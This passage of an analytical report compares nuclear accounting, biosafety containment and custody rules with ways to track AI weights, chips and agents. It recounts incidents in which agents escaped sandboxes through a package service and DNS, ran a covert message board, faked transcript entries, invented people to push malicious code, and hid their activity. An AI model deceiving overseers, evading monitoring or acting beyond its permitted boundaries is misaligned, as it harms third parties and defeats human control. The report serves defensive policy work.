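Material can be missing from the accounts without theft, because every measurement has some error and material collects in pipes and filters, where it is hard to measure. Inspectors therefore compare MUF with its standard deviation, or sigma, which describes how far measurement error alone would typically push the result from zero. If sigma is 0.3 kg, a limit of two sigma is 0.6 kg. The missing 0.8 kg exceeds that limit, so somebody has to explain it.

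With a limit of three sigma, or 0.9 kg, the same result would pass. A wider limit raises fewer false alarms but misses more thefts. If no material were missing, about one balance in 22 would fall outside the two-sigma limits by chance, but only about one in 370 would fall outside the three-sigma limits.

The calculation is simpler when the material comes in separate, identifiable pieces, such as a reactor's fuel assemblies. Staff can count these, so MUF should be exactly zero.

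The IAEA also judges missing material against a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg. The agency estimates that turning plutonium metal into bomb parts takes 7 to 10 days, and it uses such estimates to decide how soon inspectors need to detect a loss.

Between inventories, inspectors use seals and cameras to preserve "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken basis for believing that a container still holds what it held at the last check. A broken seal does not prove theft, so inspectors measure the material again to check whether any is missing.

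Even for plutonium, the method has serious limits. The glossary gives an expected error of 1% for plants that reprocess it. If such a plant handled 800 kg between two inventories, sigma would be 8 kg, so a thief could take enough for a bomb without exceeding a two-sigma limit. *Comprehensive nuclear material accounting* (Siegel, Steinbruner and Gallagher, 2014) puts the uncertainty about the world's stocks at many thousands of weapons' worth. Much of it comes from governments keeping separate books for decades without sharing them.

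### Twelve copies before and after the theft

Suppose the developer in the copied-weights case has twelve authorised copies of its best model, each in a known place. During the month it makes no new copies and deletes none. The thief copies one of the twelve. At the end of the month, staff take an inventory and find twelve copies:

MUF = (12 + 0 − 0) − 12 = 0

The balance closes and no alarm sounds. More careful measurement would not help, because the count is already exact. Staff could compare every number in all twelve files with the original and find nothing wrong.

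Nuclear accounting relies on material being conserved. If someone steals plutonium from a vault, less remains there. Reactors create and destroy plutonium, but operators can calculate the change and record it. By contrast, a thief can copy model weights and leave the original file in place. If twelve copies existed before the theft, there are now thirteen, but the company can count only the copies it can find.

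Other nuclear checks fail on weights for the same reason. When material moves between sites, the IAEA compares what the sender declared with what the receiver measured, and a shortfall may mean some of it disappeared on the way. Copying a weights file in transit creates no shortfall, because the sender and receiver both still have the whole file.

A broken seal is an even bigger problem for weights than for nuclear material. If a developer discovers an intruder on a storage server, it can't find out whether the intruder copied a file by recounting its files. It has to rely on its logs, which the intruder may have altered.

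The sum can detect an extra copy inside the company, but only if staff search places where no copy should be. An inventory that checks only the listed copies would miss it. If an employee puts an unrecorded copy on a laptop and staff find it, they have thirteen copies against twelve on the books, and MUF is −1. In a nuclear plant that processes powders or liquids, a small negative MUF is an apparent gain and may be only measurement error, but for weights it would be a clear warning.

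The significant quantity for weights would be one complete copy. A thief who has one copy can make more from it, whereas a bomb-maker needs another 8 kg of plutonium for each new bomb, so no margin of error in accounting for weights is safe.

### What a company could count instead

Accounting might still work if the company counted something other than the weights. The table shows whether each count would reveal a problem in the three test cases.

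| What the company counts | Hugging Face breach | Copied-weights case | Insider case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised copies | No | No | No |
| Uses of decryption keys | No | Only if the thief needed a key | No |
| Outgoing data | Possibly | Probably, if the file left over a monitored connection | Unlikely |
| Chips and the hours they run | No | No, because the thief has other chips | No |
| Running agents | Probably not | No | No |
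| What each agent has permission to do | Yes, if the records were complete | No | No |

None of these counts detects the insider case, because the copy, the chips and the account are all authorised, and a few evenings of searching produce little traffic. Accounting can show that something is in the wrong place or amount, but not that an authorised user is misusing it.

### Copies and keys

An AI company would have trouble deciding what counts as a copy of its weights. It may have backups, snapshots from different stages of training, compressed versions and variants with further training. A popular model also runs on many servers, each of which needs the weights in memory. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* claims that the weights of Anthropic's Claude models go to many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. If so, a complete count would need all three companies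 to cooperate.

The exercise is still worthwhile because it may turn up forgotten copies that staff can delete. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a model's weights in very few places, such as the data centre that trained it and perhaps a few others. The main purpose is to let inspectors monitor how people use the model, which is possible only if they can watch every place it runs. Another party would have to be able to verify the security of those places, since the developer's own staff might help smuggle out a copy.

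Siegel and colleagues recommend a similar change for nuclear material. Under "positive inventory control", authorities would give every item a unique identifier and know its location and form more or less continuously. A developer could track its authorised copies this way, but it would learn nothing about unauthorised ones.

Accounting for keys is more promising. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for AI chips that decrypt weights only internally and store their keys in secure hardware. A developer with such chips could record each time the hardware used a key to load the model, and compare the total with the number planned. If staff had planned 40 loadings and the log showed 41, they would have a discrepancy to investigate, even though no file was missing.

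A key is also just a number, so this works only if the key can never leave the hardware. A key that cannot leave its chip is much more like a lump of plutonium than a weights file is. But current chips fall short of this, according to the draft standard. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the host computer's processor for part of this protection, and manufacturers' security claims exclude physical attacks. The key count would also stay the same if a thief read the decrypted weights from a running chip's memory.

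### Outgoing data

The limits on outgoing data in RAND's security levels suggest also counting the data that leaves a data centre. At 1 megabyte a second, a 1-terabyte file takes about 11.6 days to send. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes of data from it over the network, whatever method they used.

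A developer can therefore keep an account of outgoing data that resembles the nuclear one. Suppose that 500 gigabytes leave the data centre in a week, and records of customers' requests account for all but 10 of them. A thief taking those 10 gigabytes each week would need 100 weeks to steal a 1-terabyte file. The IAEA calls the nuclear version "protracted diversion". It looks for this by adding up material unaccounted for (MUF) over several periods, since a series of small losses can be suspicious even if each one is within the margin of error.

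This accounting works only if the records are accurate. A thief who controlled the servers could break the weights file into pieces, disguise them as answers to customers and log them as such, and the totals would still match. A hard limit on how much data the connection can carry is more reliable because it applies no matter how the data is disguised.

The limit still has to let customers receive their text. If they receive 1 terabyte a day, any limit that allows this would also let a 1-terabyte file out in a day, although every customer would lose service and the company would surely notice. A thief who used only 1% of the capacity would need 100 days but would attract far less attention. How well the limit works therefore depends on how much unexplained traffic the company is prepared to ignore.

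Ordinary text compresses very well and weights generally do not, so a developer that compresses its outgoing text can set a lower limit on outgoing data without slowing down its customers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also describes a stricter arrangement for the most capable models, in which the strong model would give only very short answers to questions from a weaker model, and the weaker model would write the full reply. The strong model would then send out so little data that the limit could be extremely low. However, a thief can also shrink the weights by storing each number less precisely. Going from 16 bits per weight to four would cut the time needed to steal them by three-quarters, though usually making the model somewhat worse.

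Anthropic adopted limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the company's new security measures, which include controls on outgoing bandwidth and a system that requires two people to authorise certain actions. The company had not determined that the model needed this level of protection and described the step as a precaution.

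The website AI for Less Suffering quotes Anthropic as saying that it expected the limits to become low enough that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be "very difficult". This implies that they were not yet that low. The comment also shows that the limits are mainly meant to slow a theft so that it can be noticed in time, which works only if someone is watching the traffic.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would go much further. It would keep the weights in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated part of the network inside a single facility, with a physical limit on outgoing data. Any larger transfer would have to travel on an encrypted drive. Nuclear-style accounting could then be applied to the drives, since staff can number them and count them in and out. According to the draft, these restrictions might make training across several distant sites infeasible.

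Of these counts, outgoing data is the most likely to reveal that someone stole the weights by copying them. But it covers only the connections the company monitors, so it would not show a thief carrying a drive out of the building.

### Chips and the hours they run

Chips are physical objects, so they can't be copied the way files can. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools, for both model development and computing power. The equivalent of a nuclear plant's inventory is a "Hardware Inventory Report", in which a developer or data centre operator would confidentially list all its chips, servers, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems.

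Krawec rates this tool's feasibility as low. The idea is "conceptually sound", but it would need a central authority with the power to demand the reports, and none exists. The low rating therefore reflects political and institutional obstacles. It does not concern the copying problem, because Krawec's inventory counts hardware rather than weights.

Some of the nuclear method would transfer to chips directly. Inspectors do not have to check every item, because the IAEA has a formula for the number they need to sample:

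*n* = *N* × (1 − β<sup>1/*D*</sup>)

Here *N* is the number of items, *D* is the number that someone has removed or replaced with dummies, and β is the chance that inspectors miss all of them. Suppose a data centre declares 10,000 chips but has secretly sent 100 elsewhere, leaving dummies in their place. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one dummy (β = 0.1), inspectors need to check 228 chips. This assumes they can always recognise a dummy.

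A count of chips shows where they are but not what they are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes a second account for this, in which a developer's declared work should ideally explain 100% of the hours that its AI chips were active. The hours that a declared training run explains are:

hours explained = declared operations / (chip's maximum operations per hour × utilisation)

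Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that goes into useful work. Suppose a developer declares a run of 7.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations on chips that can each do 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour, at 40% utilisation. That run would account for 5 million chip-hours. If the chips were active for 6 million in total, 1 million are unaccounted for, which is enough for a second run a fifth as large.

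The result is very sensitive to utilisation, which inspectors may have to estimate. At 50% utilisation, the same declaration accounts for only 4 million hours, and the unexplained total doubles. The proposal recommends using a high estimate, so that a developer cannot hide work by claiming that its chips ran inefficiently. A developer whose chips did run inefficiently would then have to explain the extra hours.

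Inspectors could also check declarations against physical measurements such as electric current, which is harder to falsify than a software log. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the current that an Nvidia H200 chip draws during training, ordinary use and work unrelated to AI. Some recordings include periods of training hidden within declared ordinary use.

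None of this would show the developer that a thief had copied the weights, because the thief would run the model on other chips. A worldwide inspection scheme might reveal the theft if it also covered those chips. But an inspector who found unexplained chip-hours would still have to work out which model had used them, and a thief who needed only one copy of the model might use too few chips for any scheme to cover.

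### Agents and their permissions

*They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, a 2026 essay on the Fission Stack blog, argues that weights are the wrong thing to count. It responds to a U.S. Department of Energy announcement that an AI system had turned a reactor's safety analysis into 208 pages of material for a licence application in one day, a task that normally takes people four to six weeks. An AI agent would also check that such documents were ready to submit. The essay accepts that this use was probably safe, but objects that nobody outside had a formal way to verify it.

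It proposes tracking three things about each agent:

- its identity, which has to stay the same across sessions and restarts;
- its capability state, meaning its memory, its tools and whether it can copy itself;
- its lineage, the record of which agents it came from.

An agent's history would consist of four kinds of event. Someone creates it, it forks into two, it merges with another, or someone retires it. Any other change would be either a declared event or an anomaly. The essay does not write out a balance equation, but a simple one for the number of agents would be:

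expected agents = opening number + created + forks − merges − retired

If a company starts the day with 100 agents, creates 20, records five forks and three merges, and retires 40, it should have 82. If its monitors find 83 running, one is undeclared.

The essay also expresses continuity of knowledge as a number, which falls when logging fails and recovers when an independent party checks the system. If the number drops too low, the system automatically loses some permissions, so the company doesn't have to rely on someone deciding to act.

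Counting agents would probably not have helped in the Hugging Face breach, where the trouble was what the agents were doing. A record of their capabilities could have been much more useful, because a proper declaration would not have listed the message board, the internet access or the stolen credentials. But the record would have had to come from something other than the agents, since some of them faked transcript entries.

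Agents pose the same basic problem as weights because software can easily create more of them. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, avoid this by conserving what the agents are allowed to do. In their main example of the problem, an agent permitted to spend up to 100 units produces two modified successors. Each passes a safety check and inherits this permission, so together they can spend 200. Permissions can also combine dangerously. If one successor may read sensitive data and the other may send data outside the company, the pair could leak secrets even though neither could alone.

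The proposed solution is a ledger that the agents cannot edit. When an agent forks, the ledger retires it and divides its remaining budget between its successors. If it has spent 30 of its 100 units, they share the other 70, for example as 40 and 30. Restoring an earlier version of an agent does not restore money it has spent. If the company withdraws the original agent's authority, every descendant that depends on it loses its authority too, including any that were offline at the time.

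Of these proposals, this one comes closest to a conserved quantity for AI. Two agents can physically each have 100 units, but the ledger can reject the second 100, just as a bank will not let a customer spend the same money twice. Zhu and Wang prove that the totals hold under certain assumptions, and their prototype gave the expected answer in all 64 test runs.

The most demanding assumption is that every action the company wants to control must pass through a checkpoint that consults the ledger. The prototype also does not verify who is contacting it, which a real system would have to do. At Hugging Face, the agents got out through a package service that had no such checkpoint and used credentials from elsewhere. A stolen copy of a model would never consult the ledger, so it could do anything that did not need the company's permission.

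### Registers of models

Accounting also needs an initial declaration of what exists. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose that governments keep national registers of the most capable models. Developers would have to register a model before releasing it and review its entry twice a year. The entry would include the model's size, the computing power used to train it, its test results and the security measures that protect it. A developer that failed to register would be fined a percentage of its annual turnover, and businesses would have to check that any frontier model they used was on the register.

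Such a register lists models rather than individual copies, so it would not help find a stolen copy, just as a list of the car models on sale in a country would not help find a stolen car. The stolen model in the copied-weights case would already be on the register, and the theft would not change its entry. The rule for businesses might make it harder to sell access to a stolen model openly, but a thief could still use it privately.

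The proposed rule that developers register a model before release could also miss models that companies use only internally. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so it might never have appeared on a register. A government that wanted a full opening inventory would have to require registration when a company starts using a model internally.

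### Is the nuclear comparison a mistake?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison with nuclear technology in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that AI differs from it in three important ways:

- AI has uses in almost every part of the economy, while the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is in weapons.
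- Nobody can make a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, but AI has no ingredient that is as easy to withhold. Chips come closest, but smugglers already move them, and other countries may learn to make their own.
- A country either has nuclear weapons or does not, while the advantage from AI increases gradually as systems improve.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that the nuclear regime is essentially an export cartel, and that a cartel works only if its members control something others cannot get without them. They would rather build on standards bodies such as those for aviation and telecommunications. They add that pursuing an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from more practical solutions.

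Krawec takes no position on whether the world needs such an agency, but replies that these criticisms mostly concern the institution as a whole and that its tools should be assessed separately. The highest-rated tool is a database of public information such as news reports, patents and shipping records. The IAEA's version collects new material twice a day for analysts to review. Such a database does not measure radiation, and independent researchers could build one for AI without any government's permission. Voluntary reporting by companies gets a medium rating because it depends on their willingness to take part.

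Baker (2023) concludes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. The preparation would include developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing the secrets on them, and building an early, incomplete verification system that governments could later expand.

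However, Baker's argument is about training on large numbers of specialised chips. Baker also explains that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and emit radiation. Chips are at least scarce, but weights are neither scarce nor detectable from a distance.

The objection about ingredients is therefore decisive against counting weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the owner's copy in place. It is weaker against counting chips, which are scarce for now, and it hardly applies to a ledger of agents' permissions, which a company can run on its own systems without a treaty or cartel.

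The objection about gradual advantage applies even to chips. Nuclear inspectors can organise their work around 8 kg of plutonium because that amount could be enough for a bomb. Chips have no equivalent number. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* asks whether inspectors should monitor data centres with the equivalent of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and says a conclusive answer is infeasible with current information. Any number would also have to change as developers learned to do more with fewer chips.

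The most useful nuclear lesson may come from a failure of IAEA inspections. They originally concentrated on sites that governments had declared, and Baker reports that they repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite the inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system considerably. Inspectors now follow up tips from intelligence agencies and have wider rights to visit suspicious places. They can also swab surfaces for tiny particles of nuclear material, which may reveal work that stopped long ago.

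A stolen copy of a model is always at an undeclared site and, unlike nuclear material, leaves no particles for inspectors to find. Investigators would have to rely on tips, signs of the thief's chip use, or somebody recognising the model from its answers.

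## Containment and its breach

Nuclear accounting detects material missing from its proper place. Biology laboratories and chemical plants also check for material outside the barrier meant to contain it. Checking outside the barrier suits AI better, because a copied file or a straying agent can be there even when nothing is missing from inside.

### Containment and control can fail separately

Containment consists of barriers that keep something within a defined boundary, whatever it does there. A contained AI system can still disobey, for example by weakening the monitoring on its developer's own servers. In the copied-weights case, the stolen model is outside its boundary, on a computer the developer cannot reach, but it may follow the thief's every instruction.

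The Hugging Face breach began as disobedience within OpenAI's infrastructure. According to OpenAI, it started on May 8, when a training run unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using online files it could not open. The agent tried to get out through the package service, failed, and accidentally left a file there. The message board began four days later, two weeks before agents used the service to reach the internet. During those two weeks, the board was a failure of control but had not yet let anything out of the company.

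A definition of containment has to specify the boundary, just as a definition of control has to specify who holds it. OpenAI wanted to keep these agents apart, so the first note had already crossed a barrier between sandboxes.

Two other disclosures, both of problems discovered in July, distinguish loss of control from a breach of containment more clearly. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press a maintainer to approve the code, and when somebody challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet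 access and none had escaped from its sandbox, so AISI lost control of what they were doing without any breach of containment.

In Anthropic's hacking tests, containment failed first, because a mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that one company Claude attacked had the same name as the exercise's fictional target, and that a malicious package Claude published in another test ran on 15 real systems.

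Whether Anthropic had also lost control was harder to settle. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything was simulated. It later found that the models had been reckless and had explained away good evidence that the internet was real. It added that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. The finding about containment did not change, because it depended only on whether the models had reached systems they were not supposed to be able to reach.

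The main practical reason for having two definitions is that a company can establish from its network logs that something crossed a boundary, and report it, long before people agree on why it happened. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, observe that the AI safety community has largely seen this year's incidents as a crisis of alignment, and look for a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists. A company could report a containment breach without siding with either group.

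Verma, whose main concern is detection, makes the distinction in the title of the December 2026 article and notes that developers moved quickly to lock systems down after the summer's incidents. But a stronger sandbox would not have stopped the agents at AISI, which were using a permitted connection, though better monitoring might have.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the U.S. agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the guidance's term for the AI systems it covers. The definition does not require harm, and near misses have a separate category. But the word "uninstructed" excludes anything an attacker told the agent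 to do. If a hacker planted an instruction and the agent left its sandbox to carry it out, that would not in itself be a control incident, although it would plainly be a breach of containment.

In emergency planning, "containment" can also mean stopping an incident that has already begun, whereas biosafety and process safety mostly use the word for barriers that are in place beforehand. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* uses it to mean cutting off what a runaway system needs, such as data centres, networks and electricity. The system might survive containment, so responders would have to remove the threat before restoring power.

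### Four biosafety levels

The U.S. handbook *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* describes four levels of containment. It is advisory, but many agencies and institutions base their rules on it.

| Level | Suitable for organisms that | Example | Typical barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Do not usually make healthy adults ill | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Handwashing, a door that closes |
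| BSL-2 | Pose a moderate hazard | *Staphylococcus aureus* | Restricted access, cabinets for work that may create splashes or airborne droplets |
| BSL-3 | Can cause serious or fatal disease if inhaled | The tuberculosis bacterium | Two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inwards |
| BSL-4 | Often kill, with no vaccine or treatment | Marburg virus | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, in an isolated zone |

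The barriers closest to the organism, such as the cabinet, are primary barriers. The room and the building are secondary barriers.

The required biosafety level also depends on the procedure. A laboratory can use BSL-2 to test blood that may contain HIV, but needs BSL-3 to grow the virus in industrial quantities. Staff therefore have to assess the risk of each procedure as well as each organism.

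### Reporting theft, loss and release

"Select agents" are organisms and toxins that have their own federal rules because they can threaten the health of people, animals or plants. *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* explains that two government departments regulate who may possess, transfer and use them.

A laboratory must report the theft or loss of a select agent immediately, by telephone, fax or email, and send a completed form within seven days. The rules, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, require the first report to include the agent's name, the estimated quantity, and when and where it disappeared.

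A laboratory must report a release if it exposes somebody at work, or if the agent gets outside the primary barriers, even if no one is exposed. A spill on the laboratory floor can therefore be reportable even when the walls, doors and air system still contain the organism. FindLaw's *Notification of theft, loss, or release* lists what the laboratory must tell the government, including how much it released, for how long, how many people it may have exposed and what hazards remain.

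These duties apply even if no one becomes ill, and Canada's definitions are similar. According to *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022*, an exposure incident includes anything that could have caused an infection. Laboratories must also report missing organisms, and a shipment of the most sensitive organisms counts as an incident if it is more than 24 hours late.

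Most reports under such rules concern events that did little damage. *Pathogen Security* cites a review of 727 U.S. reports from 2004 to 2010, which covered 639 releases, 88 losses and no thefts. Investigators confirmed only one of the losses, a fungus that went missing in the post, and the FBI concluded that a shipping company had destroyed it. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* counts 781 people exposed over seven years, of whom 25 had a confirmed or suspected infection. A law that required reports only after someone became ill would have missed about 97% of those exposures.

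### Measuring leaks in chemical plants

Oil and chemical companies learned a similar lesson from the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. The site had been tracking injuries such as falls, which were a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. U.S. investigators called for better indicators, and in 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard for them, Recommended Practice 754.

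The standard is built around "loss of primary containment", an unplanned or uncontrolled release of any material from the tank, pipe or vessel that should hold it. Even steam counts, and so does oil that leaks from a tank but is caught by a surrounding wall, because the first barrier has still failed.

Companies sort these events into tiers:

- **Tier 1** covers the largest releases, such as 500 kg of flammable gas within an hour, or 5 kg of the most poisonous gases. A smaller release also qualifies if it has serious consequences, such as an injury that keeps a worker off the job, an official evacuation, or a fire that costs the company at least $100,000.
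- **Tier 2** has lower thresholds, typically a tenth of the amount. For the same two examples they are 50 kg and 0.5 kg.
- **Tier 3** covers smaller leaks and occasions when a safety system had to step in.
- **Tier 4** covers weaknesses in how people run the plant, such as overdue inspections.

Harm can push an event into a higher tier, but so can the amount released, even if no one is hurt. Half a tonne of gas that drifts away without igniting is a Tier 1 event, because whether it ignites is largely luck. A company can use the lower tiers to see that its pipes are getting worse before anyone dies.

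An AI rule would need to measure performance over time, which is the standard's main purpose, and also alert the authorities, which is the purpose of the select agent rules.

### How biosafety levels became AI Safety Levels

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic said were loosely modelled on biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for systems that pose no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 models showed early signs of dangerous abilities, but their advice on building a biological weapon, for example, was too unreliable to be of much use or was no better than a search engine's. ASL-3 models would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or have a limited ability to act autonomously. The policy did not yet define ASL-4 and above.

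The second version, in October 2024, redefined an ASL as a set of safeguards and used separate "capability thresholds" to determine which safeguards a model needed. This is closer to biology, where the organism has a risk group and the laboratory has a biosafety level.

Anthropic's levels were much less specific than the originals in the biosafety handbook, which specifies doors and airflow. ASL-2, for example, called for security that could "likely thwart most opportunistic attackers". Stelling and colleagues gave the policy 50% for how precisely it defined its containment measures. They found that the ASL-3 measures, which protected Anthropic's newest models at the time, read more like desired outcomes and examples than definitions.

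The levels also focused on preventing theft and misuse by customers. They did little to specify the sandbox around an agent, AI's closest equivalent to a laboratory cabinet. Anthropic's third version, from February 2026, puts more weight on regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals.

Proposals to adapt the biosafety handbook itself to AI laboratories borrow more of its content. Developers could have short published assessments of known models, like those biologists have for known organisms. The speed at which a model can copy itself might replace infectiousness in judging the risk. Careless biologists are often the first to fall ill, but AI researchers don't face that danger, so such rules might have to be legally binding.

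### A draft rule for AI

Combining the two regimes gives a possible definition. A developer would have to declare in advance where each AI system may act and where each model's weights may be. It would list every permitted opening in those boundaries and what the opening was for. A loss of containment would then occur if:

1. an AI system acts outside its declared boundary, or uses a permitted opening for another purpose; or
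2. a copy of a model's weights reaches a place outside the boundary declared for it.

The rule would apply regardless of whether harm resulted, what the system intended, or whether it was following instructions. A developer could not include another party's computers within the boundary without that party's consent, since otherwise it could avoid reporting by declaring the whole internet to be within the boundary.

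Tiers would keep small events from burying large ones.

| Tier | What has happened | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system gets into another party's computers, or usable weights leave the developer's permitted environment | Tells the government at once, and sends details within seven days |
| 2 | The system crosses the outermost boundary but gets into nobody's computers, or weights leave the permitted environment in a form that nobody outside can use | Reports within seven days |
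| 3 | Something crosses an inner barrier, but the outermost one holds | Includes it in a regular count |

Under this rule, the Hugging Face breach would have produced several reports. The first notes between agents were Tier 3, because the agents sent them through a package service meant for installing software. Reaching the internet on May 26 was Tier 2. If the reporting clock had started when OpenAI staff first noticed, the government would have heard by early June, more than five weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face, which was a Tier 1 event.

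The copied-weights case is also Tier 1, even without evidence that the thief has hurt anyone. The report would still come a month late, because the developer would notice the theft no sooner under this rule. If the thief had taken an encrypted file without the key, the weights would be unusable and the theft would be Tier 2.

In the insider case, the classification depends on whether the model itself probes the former employer's network, which hardly matters to the victim. If it does, it acts on another party's computers without consent, even if an employee told it to. That is Tier 2, or Tier 1 if the model gets in. If the employee instead pastes in a description of the network and the model only points out the weaknesses, the draft would miss the case entirely, because only an answer crossed a boundary, and it went to someone entitled to receive answers. Containment therefore can't replace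 rules about who may use a model and for what.

The AISI incident shows why it matters to record the purpose of each opening. AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. With that purpose on record, inventing people to deceive a software maintainer would clearly have been outside the boundary. A record that listed only "internet access" would have left much more room for dispute.

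### Hazards that appear only during testing

Biologists usually know what they are handling before they choose a laboratory, but a developer may discover what a new model can do only by testing it, when it is already running.

The contrast is real but easy to overstate. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes vaccine researchers who believed they were working with dead anthrax. In 2004, 49 of the 50 mice they had injected quickly died, and they found out that the anthrax was alive. Nobody was infected. In Canada, most incidents without exposure in each year from 2018 to 2022 were cases of accidentally possessing or producing an organism.

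Biologists handle this uncertainty by starting with stricter barriers than seem necessary and relaxing them as evidence comes in. AI testers have often done the reverse by switching off a new model's usual filters, so the least understood models run with the fewest safeguards. AISI says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

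Testers have good reason to remove the filters, because a test that leaves them on may underestimate the model. But they seldom need to remove every safeguard at once. They could switch off the filters on a sealed network, or allow internet access with the filters and live monitoring on. A test that must run without filters and with internet access should require special approval, just as growing a dangerous virus in bulk requires a more secure laboratory.

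A harder problem is that a model's hazard can change with its surroundings. New tools or instructions can quickly make the same weights far more dangerous, so a developer would have to repeat the assessment each time it changed either one.

### A pathogen does not look for the exit

A virus gets out when a glove tears or a filter fails. An AI agent may search for weaknesses, remember what it finds and tell others. This makes ordinary estimates of reliability misleading. Suppose each agent has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. If 20,000 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

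1 − (1 − 0.0001)<sup>20,000</sup> ≈ 86%

If the agents share a message board, one success may be enough for all of them.

Minor breaches can also make later ones more likely. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July came from a model that had trained while the first board existed. OpenAI found that severe forms of unauthorised communication increased during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. Recording minor breaches is therefore even more important for AI than for chemicals, where a small leak can reveal a weak pipe but doesn't change how the chemical behaves.

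One response is to treat a model's tendency to look for a way out as part of the hazard and measure it. Anthropic recreated the conditions of its incidents and found that Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in one test about 80% of the time, versus about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about the exact figures, but a developer could use such results to decide how strong a sandbox needs to be, much as a laboratory considers an organism's ability to spread through the air when choosing containment measures.

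Developers can also give agents less reason to break out by letting them report that they can't solve a task. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the breach, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Neither measure is reliable enough to replace the barrier. Even 30% is far too high, and AISI concludes that good containment should hold even when a model tests its boundaries. NIST, NSA and CISA also tell developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in their defences.

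### Openings that have to stay open

Like a software barrier, a BSL-4 laboratory has openings. Air leaves through very fine filters, waste goes through a steriliser, and staff shower on the way out. But an air filter can stop particles regardless of what they are, while a software barrier has to let some data through and stop other data that may look almost identical.

OpenAI gave the agents shared credentials for its package service, and the agents used these to build the first message board without exploiting any flaw. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) mentions DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, as a more obscure opening. Engineers often leave DNS open because so much other software needs it. In September, OpenAI paused training runs of its latest internal model after an agent used DNS to contact a chatbot elsewhere.

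Developers can make the openings fewer and narrower. The agencies recommend giving agents access only to a short list of approved addresses, sending that traffic through a monitored gateway, and using each virtual machine only once so that agents cannot leave notes for one another. These measures make tests slower and less realistic, and developers still have to leave one opening because a model that can't send out an answer is useless.

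Some breaches will get past any barrier, so developers also have to look for them afterwards. Routine blood tests have shown that some laboratory workers had been infected without anyone knowing of an accident. Similarly, Anthropic's first search of its transcripts, in July, missed a January incident in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Staff came across it only in August, while collecting files for METR. A reporting rule should therefore require regular searches of old records, because otherwise the developers that search least carefully will appear to have the best containment.

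## Custody of weights and chips

A company can report a breach of containment only if somebody notices that a file or an agent has crossed a boundary. Custody, by contrast, is the documented responsibility of a named person or body for a controlled item at each moment. Whoever takes custody signs for the item, looks after it and must account for it until somebody else signs.

Another test of loss is whether an authorised holder can account for the item. If none can, the organisation has lost control of it, even if nobody can prove theft or harm. This custody test requires the holder to have evidence that nothing bad has happened, whereas most AI reporting laws apply only once there is evidence that something has.

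### Lost radioactive sources

Hospitals and factories use small sealed capsules of radioactive material, called sources, to treat cancer or inspect welds. Sources are easy to lose and can kill someone who picks one up without knowing what it is. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates who may hold them.

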